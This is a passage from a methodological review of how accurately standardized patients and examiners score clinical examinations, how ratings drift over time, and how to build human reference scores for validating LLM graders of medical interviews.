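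These errors can affect students' results. Tamblyn found that students tended to score higher with less accurate SPs. Vu and Barrows concluded from several studies that minor inaccuracies could change who passed a single case, but seemed to have little effect on average scores or failure rates for a whole examination. When a student meets a dozen SPs, mistakes in different cases partly cancel out. They can't when a grader is validated on one case, so the choice of SPs matters a good deal. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, for example, had recordings of eight SPs playing a chest-pain case and used 12 encounters, four from each of the three SPs who had done the most.

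### Recording

The most direct check of SP checklists took place outside medical schools. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, sent actors with hidden recorders to see doctors at four Californian clinics. Each actor filled in a checklist of 35 to 45 items straight after the visit, and a medical records abstractor later scored the transcript on the same items. Across 40 visits, the two agreed on 91% of 1,258 items (kappa 0.81).

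Judged against the transcripts, the SPs ticked 95% of the things the doctor had done (sensitivity) and wrongly ticked 15% of the things the doctor had not done (a specificity of 85%). About two thirds of the disagreements were wrong ticks. Luck and Peabody attributed these to their instruction to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt, though unclear speech on the tapes may have contributed. They excluded 287 physical examination items because actions such as looking at the patient's ankles can't be heard on a recording.

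Heine and colleagues (2003), in *An analysis of standardised patient checklist errors*, found the same tendency in a student examination. Several reviewers made a key for each encounter, and most of the SPs' errors against it favoured the student. SPs made more errors on history items than on the physical examination, perhaps because being examined is easier to remember than which of thirty questions the student asked. Wrong ticks and missed ticks partly cancelled out in the total, which is reassuring for a pass mark based on totals but doesn't make feedback on individual items more accurate.

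Crediting items that a candidate missed can also help weak candidates more than strong ones. Suppose an SP with the error rates from the Californian clinics scores a 30-item checklist. A candidate who did 24 of the items would receive an average of 22.8 deserved ticks and 0.9 undeserved ones, a total of 23.7. A candidate who did only 12 would receive 11.4 and 2.7, a total of 14.1. The strong candidate's score is about right, but the weak candidate gains about two points. Luck and Peabody's SPs did not show this pattern. Their totals rose almost one for one with the transcript totals (a slope of 1.03), whereas constant error rates would have given a slope of 0.80. The error rates must therefore have varied between visits, which can't be seen from the overall agreement of 91%. A validation study should report error rates for weak and strong performances separately.

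Vu and colleagues (1992), in *Standardized (simulated) patients' accuracy in recording clinical performance check-list items*, found that SPs' accuracy depended on the length of the checklist and on the type and clarity of its items. Their accuracy stayed level through a day of testing and through a 15-day examination. This is good evidence that SPs do not get worse at recording facts within a few weeks, although their severity on rating scales can still drift.

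Checklist length seems to matter less to someone who only watches. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) asked 57 emergency physicians to score four scripted videos, two with a 20-item checklist and two with a 40-item one. On the 20 core items on both lists, accuracy was 85.6% with the short list and 84.5% with the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The SPs in Vu's study used lists of five to 30 items, so the physicians stayed accurate on a longer list than any the SPs had used. But the physicians could tick items while the video played, whereas an SP has to act the part first and then fill in the form from memory.

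Hurley's results also give reason not to treat doctors' marks as correct. The physicians had no special training for the task, and their individual accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 92.2%. On the vertigo station, their average accuracy was below 77% with either list. Hurley and colleagues suggest that accuracy below 90 to 95% would probably be unacceptable in a high-stakes examination.

*Effects of item and rater characteristics on checklist recording* (2005) compared 3,179 pairs of history items that an SP and a clinician had both recorded. The SP and clinician agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was better on items with two possible scores than on items with three, so adding a "partly done" category tends to lower agreement. Other properties of the items made little difference after adjustment for the remaining factors, which seems to conflict with Vu's finding on clarity. But Vu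 measured accuracy, while this study measured agreement. An unclear item can lead an SP and a clinician to make the same mistake, which lowers accuracy but not agreement.

Agreement was also higher when the clinician had written the station and trained the SP. The trainer may have taught the SP to record accurately, or the SP may have picked up the trainer's personal reading of the items. Both explanations fit the result equally well, and distinguishing them would require a clinician from outside the project or an answer key made from the recordings.

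Some researchers avoid relying on SPs' memory. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, SPs made covert visits to Chinese health centres with hidden recorders, and trained investigators scored the recordings.

### How SPs learn to score

Training programmes differ, but a thorough one takes an SP through these steps:

1. The SP learns the script. Luck and Peabody's actors attended five sessions in groups of three, where they practised playing the patient and also observing and remembering what the doctor did.
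2. The trainer explains each checklist item, and the SP practises scoring. Dickter, Stielstra and Lineberry (2015), in *Interrater Reliability of Standardized Actors Versus Nonactors in a Simulation Based Assessment*, describe an eight-hour version. The raters discussed every item, scored short videos of clear examples, talked through hypothetical cases, scored ambiguous examples, and finally scored six full-length recordings on their own.
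3. The trainer compares the SP's ticks with a key. Making the key takes some care. For Hurley's videos, four physicians watched the tapes repeatedly and discussed every disagreement until they had settled it.
4. The SP must reach a threshold, such as 90% agreement with the key, before scoring real candidates.
5. During the examination, the trainer checks some encounters against a key and gives the SP feedback.

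Programmes often skimp on the certification in step 4. In Tamblyn's examination, the SPs practised with the forms, but nobody tested beforehand how consistently they scored. When SPs later rated the same encounters, their overall agreement was only 0.41, and some scored systematically higher than others.

A threshold is only useful if the test is long enough. An SP whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one in five chance of meeting a 90% threshold on one 20-item practice interview, but less than a 1% chance across five interviews with 100 items in total. The threshold should also apply separately to items that the candidate did and did not do. Otherwise, an SP can reach 90% on an easy checklist by ticking everything.

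Training alone may not be enough to make raters reliable. Dickter and colleagues gave the same kind of training to six SPs and to six other people, mostly graduate students from outside medicine. All twelve then scored videos of 21 students working with a patient, her son and other health professionals. The reliability of a single rater was 0.74 for the SPs and 0.40 for the others. Together, the SPs had taken part in more than 150 of these encounters and had discussed their ratings afterwards, so practice with the scenario probably helped. However, the study did not compare the ratings with a key, and people who discuss their ratings for months can also come to make the same mistakes.

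*Effect of Varying Amounts of Feedback on Standardized Patient Checklist Accuracy* (Wallace, Heine and colleagues, 1999) tested the final step, feedback, in an experiment covering 298 encounters and 6,566 checklist items. During the examination, some SPs received no feedback on their checklists, some received it at random, and some received it constantly. Random feedback produced significantly higher accuracy than none. Constant feedback was not significantly better than random feedback, so a school can probably get most of the benefit by checking a sample of encounters, though constant feedback might add a small gain.

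### Standardized examinees and scripted transcripts

Making a key from recordings is slow, and the key can also contain errors. In *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997) instead set the correct score before the interview. They trained internal medicine residents to pose as ordinary students in a 12-case examination. On six of the cases, "strong" examinees learned to do 80% of the checklist items and "weak" ones learned to do 40%. The researchers chose the specific items in advance.

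Seven of these standardized examinees sat the examination, and the SPs detected none of them. This mattered because an SP who recognises a test may record more carefully than usual. Across 40 encounters and 659 items, the SPs' records differed from the plan 84 times. A difference could mean that the SP had recorded wrongly or that the resident had forgotten the plan, so the researchers reviewed the video of any case with agreement below 85%. They estimated that the residents followed their training on 97% of items and that the SPs recorded 91% correctly. The corrected averages were 77.3% for the strong examinees and 44.0% for the weak.

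The 91% happens to match the agreement in Luck and Peabody's clinics. It may be slightly too high, because the video was reviewed only when the SP's record disagreed with the plan. If a resident forgot to ask a planned question and the SP ticked it anyway, the record would match the plan and both errors would go unnoticed. Most of the discrepancies the video review found concerned communication skills, where it is harder to say what counts as doing the item.

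Scripted transcripts can test an LLM grader in much the same way. The test writer chooses which checklist items the candidate will cover, writes an interview to fit, and has a second person confirm the score of every item from the text. Fidelity is less of a problem than with residents, because a transcript does not forget its lines. The writer can also change a single exchange and leave everything else alone, which no human examinee could do reliably. For the item "Asks whether the pain spreads" in the chest-pain station, a set of variants might look like this:

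| What happens in the transcript | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Candidate asks, "Do you feel it anywhere else?" | Done |
| SP volunteers the left arm; candidate moves on | Not done |
| SP volunteers the left arm; candidate asks, "Anywhere besides the arm?" | Done |
| Candidate asks whether the pain is getting worse; SP replies that it now reaches his jaw | Not done |
| SP volunteers the left arm; candidate later says, "So it goes down your arm" | The rubric must decide |

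A grader that looks for the topic instead of the question will fail the second and fourth variants. The last variant tests the rubric more than the grader. If two clinicians disagree about the correct score, the item needs rewriting before anyone counts the model's score as an error.

The test needs plenty of weak performances because they contain the most omissions. Ten transcripts at the 40% level, with 20 items each, contain 120 items that the candidate did not do, while ten strong transcripts would contain only 40. If the grader correctly withholds credit on 102 of the 120, its specificity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 90%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because errors within one transcript tend to be correlated.

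Scripted transcripts have weaknesses too. Written dialogue is tidier than speech, with fewer interruptions and half-finished questions, so a grader may do better on it than on real interviews. Having people perform the scripts aloud and running the audio through the usual transcription software would make the test more realistic, though someone must then check that the performers kept to the script. If an LLM writes the scripts, it may phrase questions in ways that a similar model can easily recognise. The method works best for checklists, because a writer can script an interview to score exactly 8 out of 20 on a checklist but not exactly 3 out of 5 on empathy. To test empathy ratings, a writer can instead produce two versions of an interview that differ only in whether one reply is kind or dismissive, and check that the grader scores the kinder version higher.

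### Prompt development compared with rater training

Much of what a trainer does with an SP has an equivalent in the development of a grader.

| Training an SP | Developing an LLM grader |
|---|---|
| Trainer explains what each item means | Rubric defines each item, with examples that do and do not count |
| SP practises, and trainer corrects mistakes against a key | Developer runs the prompt on practice transcripts and revises it |
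| SP passes a certification test | Frozen grader scores transcripts that played no part in its development |
| Trainer gives feedback during the examination | Staff check a sample of scores, but any change to the prompt makes a new grader |

An LLM grader depends more on written definitions than an SP does. An SP who is puzzled by an item can ask the trainer, and learns things from the discussion that nobody writes down, such as the instruction to give candidates the benefit of the doubt. SPs who have heard that instruction will tick doubtful items, while a grader told to credit only what it can quote from the transcript will leave them blank. This disagreement comes from following different rules, and the developer has to decide which rule the examination should use.

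Feedback during the examination carries over least well to LLM graders. Wallace's SPs improved as they went along, which was the purpose of the feedback. A frozen grader does not learn from corrections, and editing its prompt partway through would treat later candidates differently from earlier ones. Spot checks are still worth doing to find faults that may require rescoring everyone.

A developer also can't assume that an LLM grader makes errors for the same reasons people do. Long checklists strain an SP's memory, whereas the model can refer to the whole transcript while scoring. It might still score 40 items less accurately than 20 for other reasons. A developer could find out easily with Hurley's design, by scoring the same transcripts with the core items alone and again with the extra items mixed in, then comparing accuracy on the core items.

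The certification step is the easiest to spoil. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a prompt, each of which would score 85% of items correctly in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 item scores. If their errors were independent, the best version would be expected to score about 90% by luck alone. The developer would then report 90% for a prompt that will score 85% on new transcripts. Prompts for one model share many errors, so the real inflation would usually be smaller, but measuring it requires new transcripts.

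Editing a prompt to fix particular mistakes does more damage. A developer notices that the grader missed "Did your dad have a dodgy heart?" and adds the phrase to the rubric as an example. The grader now scores that transcript correctly but may be no better at recognising the next student's wording. The equivalent with an SP would be going over the answers to the certification video and then using the same video for the test. Tamblyn faced a mild form of this problem with the people who rated portrayal. They had to score ten encounters twice, the second time within a week, with at least 90% agreement. She acknowledged that memory of the first round might have raised their agreement.

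Tuning can also make the grader reproduce errors in the scores it is tuned to match. If those scores are SPs' checklist marks, and SPs err in the student's favour, a developer who revises the prompt until the grader matches them will make it too generous, so that it agrees more with other SPs but is less accurate.

The remedy is to set the test transcripts aside before writing the first prompt and to score them only once, after freezing the grader. If the developer revises the prompt after a disappointing result, those transcripts become practice material and the next test needs new ones. All transcripts from one student should go in the same set, since the student's habitual phrases could otherwise appear in both practice and test material. If the school plans to use the grader with new SPs or cases, the test set should include SPs and cases absent from the practice set.

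## How human ratings drift within a session and over months

Certification shows how an SP or examiner scores on one occasion, but the same person may score differently later that day or months later. Vu's SPs recorded facts equally well throughout a 15-day examination, but ratings of quality have been less steady.

Researchers use "drift" for several changes. An examiner may become stricter or more lenient during a session, or a rater's severity may change over months. A case may also become easier or harder between administrations, perhaps because a new SP plays it differently or because candidates have heard about it. All of these changes move average scores, but they need different remedies, since re-estimating a rater's severity does not correct for candidates knowing a case in advance.

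### Trends in live examinations

Studies of single sessions often use the acronym DRIFT, for differential rater functioning over time. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) applied the many-facet Rasch model to it in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, some years before medical educators took it up.

McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, followed 14 internal medicine residents through a practice OSCE of ten stations, each with one rater. Ratings rose by 0.88 percentage points per time slot (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.38), so a resident who reached a station in the tenth slot could expect about eight points more than one who started there. The rise was steeper on the harder stations (1.24 points per slot) than on the easier ones (0.52), though the intervals for the two slopes overlap substantially.

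Hope and Cameron found the opposite among 278 third-year medical students (reviewed in Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022, *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*). Marks fell by 0.14 percentage points per slot, leaving the last group's scores 3.27% lower than the first group's. Marks in a computer-scored section stayed level over the same two days, so the later students were probably not weaker in general. They could still have been weaker at the clinical stations, which tested other skills.

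A third examination showed hardly any drift. Coetzee and Monteiro (2019), in *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, analysed five administrations of a 12-station OSCE for internationally educated nurses in Ontario. They tested 228 sets of scores, each from an examiner at one station, and found a significant trend in only one. That examiner grew harsher, which changed one candidate's result. If the study used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced about 11 significant trends, so one is not evidence of drift. But an examiner sees few candidates in a session, so a small trend is easy to miss.

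Trends in live scores are also hard to interpret. All the candidates in a circuit change stations at the same time, so an examiner's fifth candidate has usually already been through four stations. Because examiners and candidates gain experience together, an analyst with only the live scores from one circuit can't tell whether an examiner is becoming more generous or the candidates are settling in.

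Candidates probably do settle into the format. *The effects of task sequence on examinee performance* (2004) analysed over 11,000 people who took a ten-station SP assessment and found that scores rose slightly during the assessment, mostly over the first few encounters. The paper gives growing comfort with the format as a likely reason, but the cause was difficult to establish.

Comparing candidates who sit on different days removes this problem, because each day starts fresh, but creates others. In *Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers*, the odds of passing a station rose by 20% a day over a five-day examination, and weaker students benefited most. At that rate, a student with an 80% chance of passing a station on the first day would have an 89% chance on the fifth. The examiners may have become more lenient, but later students also had up to four days to hear about the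 stations.

### The same performance, early and late

A study has to hold the performance constant to isolate the examiner's effect on scores. Yeates and colleagues did this by placing videos among the live candidates in a third-year OSCE at Keele University in England. The examination had 113 students and 12 ten-minute stations over three days. Four circuits ran in parallel, morning and afternoon, mostly with different examiners in the two halves of the day. At each station the examiner rated five domains from 1 to 4 and gave a global grade from 1 to 7, so a station score could range from 6 to 27.

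The research team filmed a few volunteer students at the stations. Some of the examiners then scored four of these videos on a tablet between their live candidates. The team planned for half of these examiners to see videos A and B early in the session and C and D late, and for the other half to do the reverse. The team had collected these scores to adjust for differences between circuits, and later realised that they could also use the varied order to look for drift.

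Thirty-eight examiners gave 157 video scores. Scores in the first eight positions of an examiner's sequence counted as early and the rest as late. Adjusted for video and examiner, scores averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late (p < 0.001).

A recorded performance is the same at every viewing, so the gap between early and late scores can't come from the student or SP tiring, improving or hearing about the station in advance. Differences in quality between the videos don't explain it either, because each video appeared early for some examiners and late for others. The adjustment removed constant differences in examiner severity, so the remaining explanation is that the examiners' scoring changed. The examiners knew when they were watching a video, which may have made them more attentive, but this could explain the gap only if it affected late videos differently from early ones.

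Across all the scores examiners awarded during the examination, live and video, the average fell by 0.06 points per position, which was not significant (p = 0.09). Early and late positions were about eight places apart on average, so this slope implies a fall of half a point, with a margin of error that reaches about one point. The margin of error for the fall on the videos runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.0 points, so a true drift of a little under one point would fit both results. If live candidates improved as they went round, that could also have hidden some of the examiners' growing strictness.

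A drift of 1.3 points is small compared with the differences between examiners, whose estimated average scores on the videos ranged from 13 to 26. But 24% of all performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result at that station.

Within a single rotation, much of the effect cancels out, since every candidate has some early stations and some late ones. It does not cancel when the same examiners stay on for a second group of candidates, because they are stricter with that group at every station. The effect may also matter where candidates must pass a minimum number of stations, because failing one more station can make a candidate fail the whole examination. Yeates and colleagues suggest moving candidates between early and late groups from one day to the next. They also point out that the number of stations affects reliability more than drift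 of this size does, so a school should not cut stations to keep its examiners fresh.

### Contrast with the previous candidate

An examiner's standard may also shift from one candidate to the next. In a contrast effect, an average performance looks poor after a good one and good after a poor one. Several experiments by Yeates and colleagues found this effect before the Keele study.

In the first study, physicians watched either three good or three poor videos of trainee doctors, then scored the same three borderline ones. Those who had seen the good trainees gave the borderline performances failing scores 55% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had seen the poor trainees. Yeates and colleagues note in the Keele paper that this effect accounted for more of the variance in scores (24%) than the physicians' general strictness or leniency (18%).

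In *'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013), two groups of consultants rated the same videos in opposite orders. The group that went from best to worst gave an average score of 2.97, and the group that went from worst to best gave 3.50. On average, the first group estimated that 57% of trainees at that stage would do better, and the second estimated 43%, so the order had changed the consultants' idea of a typical trainee. Their confidence in a rating was unrelated to the size of the effect, which means a programme can't find the affected scores by asking raters how sure they are.

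A single previous performance is enough to produce the effect. *Relatively speaking* (Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, 2015) found that clinicians gave a good performance 5.01 after a poor one and 4.36 with nothing before it to bias them. Their written comments also became warmer or harsher, although they commented on much the same points. This counts against the idea that raters form a stable impression and only have trouble turning it into a score.

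Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, found that in two real assessments, a British clinical assessment and a Canadian admissions interview, scores tended to be lower when the preceding candidates had scored well. The relationship explained up to 11% of the variance and persisted after examiners had seen several candidates.

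The Keele study found no such contrast effect. Videos averaged 19.5 after relatively strong live candidates and 18.9 after relatively weak ones. Contrast predicts the opposite, but the difference could easily be chance. An effect as large as in the experiments would have been around two points, and a rough calculation from the published test statistic suggests that an effect of more than about 0.8 points is unlikely.

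The experiments used deliberately good and poor performances, while the preceding candidates at Keele were not selected for how well they performed. Even in the "weak" condition, the average of those candidates was below the pass mark only 36% of the time. The Keele examiners were also given the diagnosis and task-specific prompts. In the workplace assessments that the experiments imitated, the assessor has to diagnose the patient as well as judge the trainee, and may have less attention left for applying a fixed standard. Nobody has yet varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which of them protected the Keele scores.

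Where contrast occurs, it may be less fair than a steady drift. Candidates usually follow the same person around the whole circuit, so someone who comes after an outstanding student could lose marks at every station. A generalizability study would count this loss as variance between candidates because it looks like a consistent difference in ability, so the bias could raise the reliability coefficient. Drift within a session mostly adds to the error term instead.

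### Severity over months

*An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested whether raters' severity stayed constant on four components of Step 2 CS, which corrected scores for severity. It found that estimates of a rater's severity could lose much of their value over months, so a programme may not be able to measure severity once and correct every later score. In some cases, scores with the old correction were worse than uncorrected scores.

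An SP who scored candidates two points too low in January might score them one point too high by June. If the programme still adds the two-point correction it calculated in January, the June scores will be three points too high.

Subtracting old severity estimates can also increase the variance in severity across a whole group of raters. Suppose the spread of severity is the same in both periods, the programme measured the earlier severities perfectly, and r is the correlation between a rater's earlier and later severity. Subtracting the old estimates then leaves 2(1 − r) times the original severity variance, so it reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5. Multiplying each estimate by r before subtracting it leaves 1 − r² times the original variance, so it never increases the variance.

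| Correlation between old and current severity | Severity variance left after full correction | Severity variance left after correction multiplied by r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 150% | 94% |

Real estimates contain error, so the full correction stops helping somewhat earlier than this. The partial correction is safer, but it requires knowing r, which a programme can learn only by measuring the same raters again.

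Raters' severity has also changed in other kinds of examination. The psychometrician Mary Lunz placed judges from several years of clinical examinations on a common scale. Some were consistent, but two went from relatively severe to relatively lenient. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, cites two other studies. In an earlier study, Lunz and Stahl found significant instability in two of three grading periods, and Congdon and McQueen found that severity differed between days of a seven-day scoring session.

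Park followed the same raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, and also simulated drift. In the simulations, changes in severity hardly affected how accurately a statistical model sorted the responses into score levels. Changes in discrimination, meaning how well a rater separates better work from worse, reduced that accuracy more. Park's model can allow for a rater who has become strict because it estimates the raters' severity along with the quality of the work. The severity result is therefore less reassuring for an examination that adds up marks and applies a fixed pass mark, which makes no such correction.

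Drift across a large pool of raters can be slight. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes school tests on which the cumulative drift changed students' scores by less than one point on scales several hundred points long. Some raters' drift may cancel out in such a pool, but a clinical candidate meets perhaps a dozen SPs, so their drift is much less likely to cancel out.

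### When the case changes

Comparing average scores on the same case at different times can suggest whether it has become easier. McKinley and Boulet compared scores over the four quarters of a year, using about 13,000 encounters between SPs and 5,335 international medical graduates. Baig and Violato give McKinley and Boulet's results as effect sizes, the change in average score divided by the standard deviation. These averaged only 0.08, but ranged from −0.51 to 0.48 for individual matched encounters. If scores on a case have a standard deviation of 10 points, the extremes are changes of about five points, which a programme would have missed if it checked only its overall average.

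Such changes can occur even when the case stays the same. The SP may have started to volunteer more information, or the candidates may have been better that quarter. If the SP also fills in the checklist, scoring more or less strictly would have the same effect on the average as portraying the patient differently.

Baig and Violato studied six stations that an Alberta programme used twice, a year apart, with new candidates and a new sample of SPs and examiners the second time. They estimated each station's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply its items separated stronger candidates from weaker ones. None of the six changed significantly in difficulty, and only the hand injury station changed in discrimination. They concluded that the stations were stable enough to use again.

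In the published estimates, five of the six stations became easier, by 0.17 to 0.36 units on the model's scale, and one became harder by 0.26. The significance tests compared only 14 to 30 items within each station, so they could easily have missed changes of this size. The analysis also assumed that both years' candidates came from the same population. A slightly stronger second group would have made most stations look easier, as would leaked cases or more lenient examiners.

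In a later study, *A many‐facet Rasch measurement model approach to investigating objective structured clinical examination*, Coetzee, Monteiro and Amirthalingam (2025) followed 12 cases over seven administrations of the Ontario nursing examination, using a model that separated examiner effects from case effects. Every case drifted, by an average of 0.21 logits, enough to change a candidate's chance of credit on a yes/no item from 50% to about 55%. Drift significantly affected score decisions in 1.19% of the estimates, or one case in one administration (1 of 84). There it reached 0.58 logits, which would move the same candidate from 50% to 64%. Three cases also shifted steadily in one direction. These deserve more attention than cases that fluctuate, because the change will accumulate if nobody intervenes.

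### Why ratings drift

McLaughlin and colleagues suspected fatigue and had predicted that it would produce a steeper trend on difficult stations. They found one, but it could also arise because candidates who are learning the format have more to gain on difficult stations. The fatigue explanation is also weak because it fits a trend in either direction, including the rise in McLaughlin's scores and the fall in Keele's. A tired examiner might stop noticing omissions and give higher marks, or lose patience and give lower ones. A better test would give some examiners a break and compare how they score the same videos before and after it.

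To check for warm-up, McLaughlin and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the first two stations. The upward trend remained, so a brief settling-in period for examiners or candidates is an unlikely explanation, but the result does not rule out slower learning.

Hope and Cameron attributed the falling marks in their study to examiners' growing experience and to the number of successful candidates the examiners had seen. Yeates and colleagues similarly suggest that examiners are reluctant to fail anyone while they are unsure of the standard, and mark more harshly once they feel confident. Both explanations fit falling scores but not the rising scores McLaughlin found. The contrast experiments support the general idea that examiners judge by comparison, but the Keele examiners became stricter without reacting measurably to the last few candidates, so any shift in their standard must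 have been slower than the one in the experiments.

Some kinds of scoring may drift more than others. Harik and colleagues proposed that the type of scale affects how quickly severity corrections become outdated. The school tests fit this idea, since mathematics scoring was relatively stable while essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Vu's finding about SPs' checklists also fits. But mathematics answers differ from essays in much more than their scales, and Vu measured accuracy while the other studies measured severity. To isolate the effect of the scale, the same raters would have to score the same performances on both types of scale, several months apart.

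Training may also help. Coetzee and Monteiro suggest that one reason the nurse examiners in Ontario barely drifted was their two-phase training, which they describe as rigorous. There was no comparison group of less trained examiners, so this remains a guess. The Keele examiners had also practised on videos and discussed their scores several months earlier, but they still drifted.

### How programmes monitor drift

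A common approach to detecting drift is to estimate each rater's severity separately for each period and flag raters whose severity has changed. To be comparable, the periods need something in common, such as raters who took part in both. If those raters have become more lenient, the whole scale shifts too, and later candidates will look better than they are.

Tracking severity alone can miss other kinds of drift. A rater who begins to give everyone a 3 out of 5 may keep the same average while no longer distinguishing good candidates from poor ones. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) describes indices for changes in accuracy and in the use of score categories, and demonstrates them on the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature examination.

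A more direct check is to have raters rescore a fixed set of recorded performances, called an anchor set, at intervals. Since the performances haven't changed, any change in the scores comes from the raters. Raters should not know which recordings are old, or see them so often that they remember the scores.

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn that comparing old and new averages can show drift where there is none, because of how programmes choose the old work to rescore. Suppose that raters originally marked an item "done" in 80% of recordings and that their severity has not changed since. Like all raters, they are slightly inconsistent, so when they rescore they repeat 90% of the "done" marks but only 60% of the "not done" marks. In a representative sample of 100 recordings, they would mark 80 as done, the same as before (72 of the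 original 80 plus 8 of the other 20).

To include plenty of omissions, the programme instead picks 50 recordings originally marked "done" and 50 originally marked "not done". The raters now mark 45 of the first group and 20 of the second as "done", for a total of 65 compared with 50 originally. They look much more lenient only because the programme selected so many recordings originally marked "not done", some of them by mistake.

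Donoghue and Sgammato propose comparing the new ratings with second ratings made at the time of the original scoring. If the programme had a second rater score some recordings then, it can check how often that rater marked "done" where the first had marked "not done". If the rate was 40% then and is 40% now, there has been no drift. In their simulations, tests based on this comparison detected real drift well and rarely raised false alarms. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same problem arises when comparing human scores with an automated engine's, or an old engine's scores with a new one's.

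Embedding videos among live candidates, as at Keele, checks for drift during the session. It takes some of the examiners' time, and four videos per examiner are too few to judge one person's drift, though they can reveal a trend across a few dozen examiners.

Some later versions of the many-facet Rasch model let a rater's severity vary over time. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) add two other kinds of change. One term lets a rater's bias towards a candidate depend on the previous candidate's ability, which would capture a contrast effect. Another lets the rater's discrimination change smoothly over the sequence, as it might with fatigue or learning. They apply the model to smell ratings and to a clinical assessment of 30 people by a small panel of raters.

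These models still depend on how the programme collected the scores. If all the raters score the candidates only once, live, as the candidates progress, a model can describe the trend but can't show whether it comes from the raters or the candidates. Having some raters score the recordings in a different order would make it possible to separate the two.

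## Building a human reference standard for the LLM grader

A validation study compares the LLM grader's scores with a reference standard of human scores and counts each difference as the grader's error. If the human score is wrong, a correct score from the grader is counted as an error. *Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model* (Burke et al., 2024) gives an early example of errors in human scores. At a single medical school, 168 first-year students each saw an SP and then wrote a note about the encounter. Four SPs each checked a quarter of the notes for 85 elements, such as sudden onset. ChatGPT 3.5 checked the same notes. One reviewer then went through both sets of scores, and a second checked the first reviewer's work. Of 14,280 scores each, the SPs got 7.2% wrong and ChatGPT got 1.0% wrong.

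The SPs made 1,023 errors and ChatGPT made 145, so their scores must have differed in 878 to 1,168 cases. A study that treated the SPs' scores as correct would have reported an error rate of 6 to 8% for ChatGPT. Nearly all of those errors would have been the SPs', so a better model could hardly have lowered the rate.

Written notes are an easy case for an LLM, because all the evidence is on the page. Burke and colleagues also don't report whether the reviewers knew which scores came from ChatGPT. Building a reference standard for interviews involves more decisions, and each option has drawbacks.

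### Who rates

SPs' own scores take the least extra work to collect, since SPs fill in the form anyway. For communication, they also record the patient's own judgment. But SPs work from memory and tend to err in the student's favour. Each SP also sees only some of the candidates, so strict scoring by one SP can be mistaken for a weak group of candidates.

Live examiners know more medicine but pose the same problem. *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019) analysed a German examination in which 23 general practitioners graded 169 students, with one examiner at each station. After adjustment for students' results at the other stations, differences between examiners accounted for 20 to 50% of the variance in grades. The school lacked the resources for a second examiner at each station, and Spanke and colleagues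 say many other schools do too.

The Beijing study of DeepSeek-V3 also had one faculty rater per student. After accounting for the LLM score and the case, Gao and colleagues found that differences between raters made up 37% of the remaining variance in faculty total scores and 52% in communication scores. One rater gave ten students a median score of 87.2, while another gave nine students a median of 95. The LLM's medians for the same groups were 91 and 94. The first rater was probably stricter, but confirming this would require a second person to score the same interviews.

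The type of rater matters even when average scores are similar. In *A comparison of physician examiners and trained assessors* (Humphrey-Murto, Smee and colleagues, 2005), trained health care workers scored three history-taking stations of the Canadian licensing examination alongside physicians. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but using the trained assessors' scores instead of the physicians' would have misclassified between 14% and 25% of candidates as passing or failing. Some of these differences would also occur between two physicians. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues considered trained assessors a possible alternative to physicians for scoring checklists but not for giving global ratings.

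Independent experts who score recordings afterwards can replay a passage, and an organiser can give each of them a mix of candidates. This is expensive, because three experts need a combined 75 hours to watch 100 interviews of 15 minutes. Experts can also disagree. In *Interobserver variability among faculty in evaluations of residents' clinical skills* (1999), emergency medicine faculty watched videos of residents with SPs and reached 80% agreement on 74% of the checklist items for chest pain, but on only 30% of those for abdominal pain. Experts need to practise with the rubric as much as SPs do, and they need a rule on whether to give candidates the benefit of the doubt. The person who wrote the grader's prompt should not be one of the experts, because the prompt already contains that person's reading of the items.

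### What the raters see

Human raters can score from the live encounter, a video or a transcript. If they score from video and the LLM grader disagrees with them, the grader may have misread the transcript, or the transcript may have left something out. Having the raters score from the transcript rules out the second explanation. The grader will usually look better, but the result then shows only how well it reads transcripts. A school that wants to replace an examiner in the room needs to know about both kinds of error.

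One affordable compromise is to have experts score the interviews from video as the main reference, and have other experts with the same training score a subset from transcripts. The gap between the two sets of scores estimates how much a careful reader loses by not seeing the interview.

Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, combined human ratings from two viewpoints. Thirteen SPs rated communication skills during the encounter, and four professional SPs independently rated the videos. The LLM read automatic transcripts. To form the reference, Hasan and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores using that rater's lowest and highest scores, then averaged the human ratings. Rescaling removes much of the difference in severity between raters, but it also discards the level of the original scores. The average can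 therefore show whether the LLM ranks candidates as people do, but not whether it would pass as many of them. The 13 SPs were also treated as one rater, so differences in severity among them remain in the reference.

### How many raters score each interview

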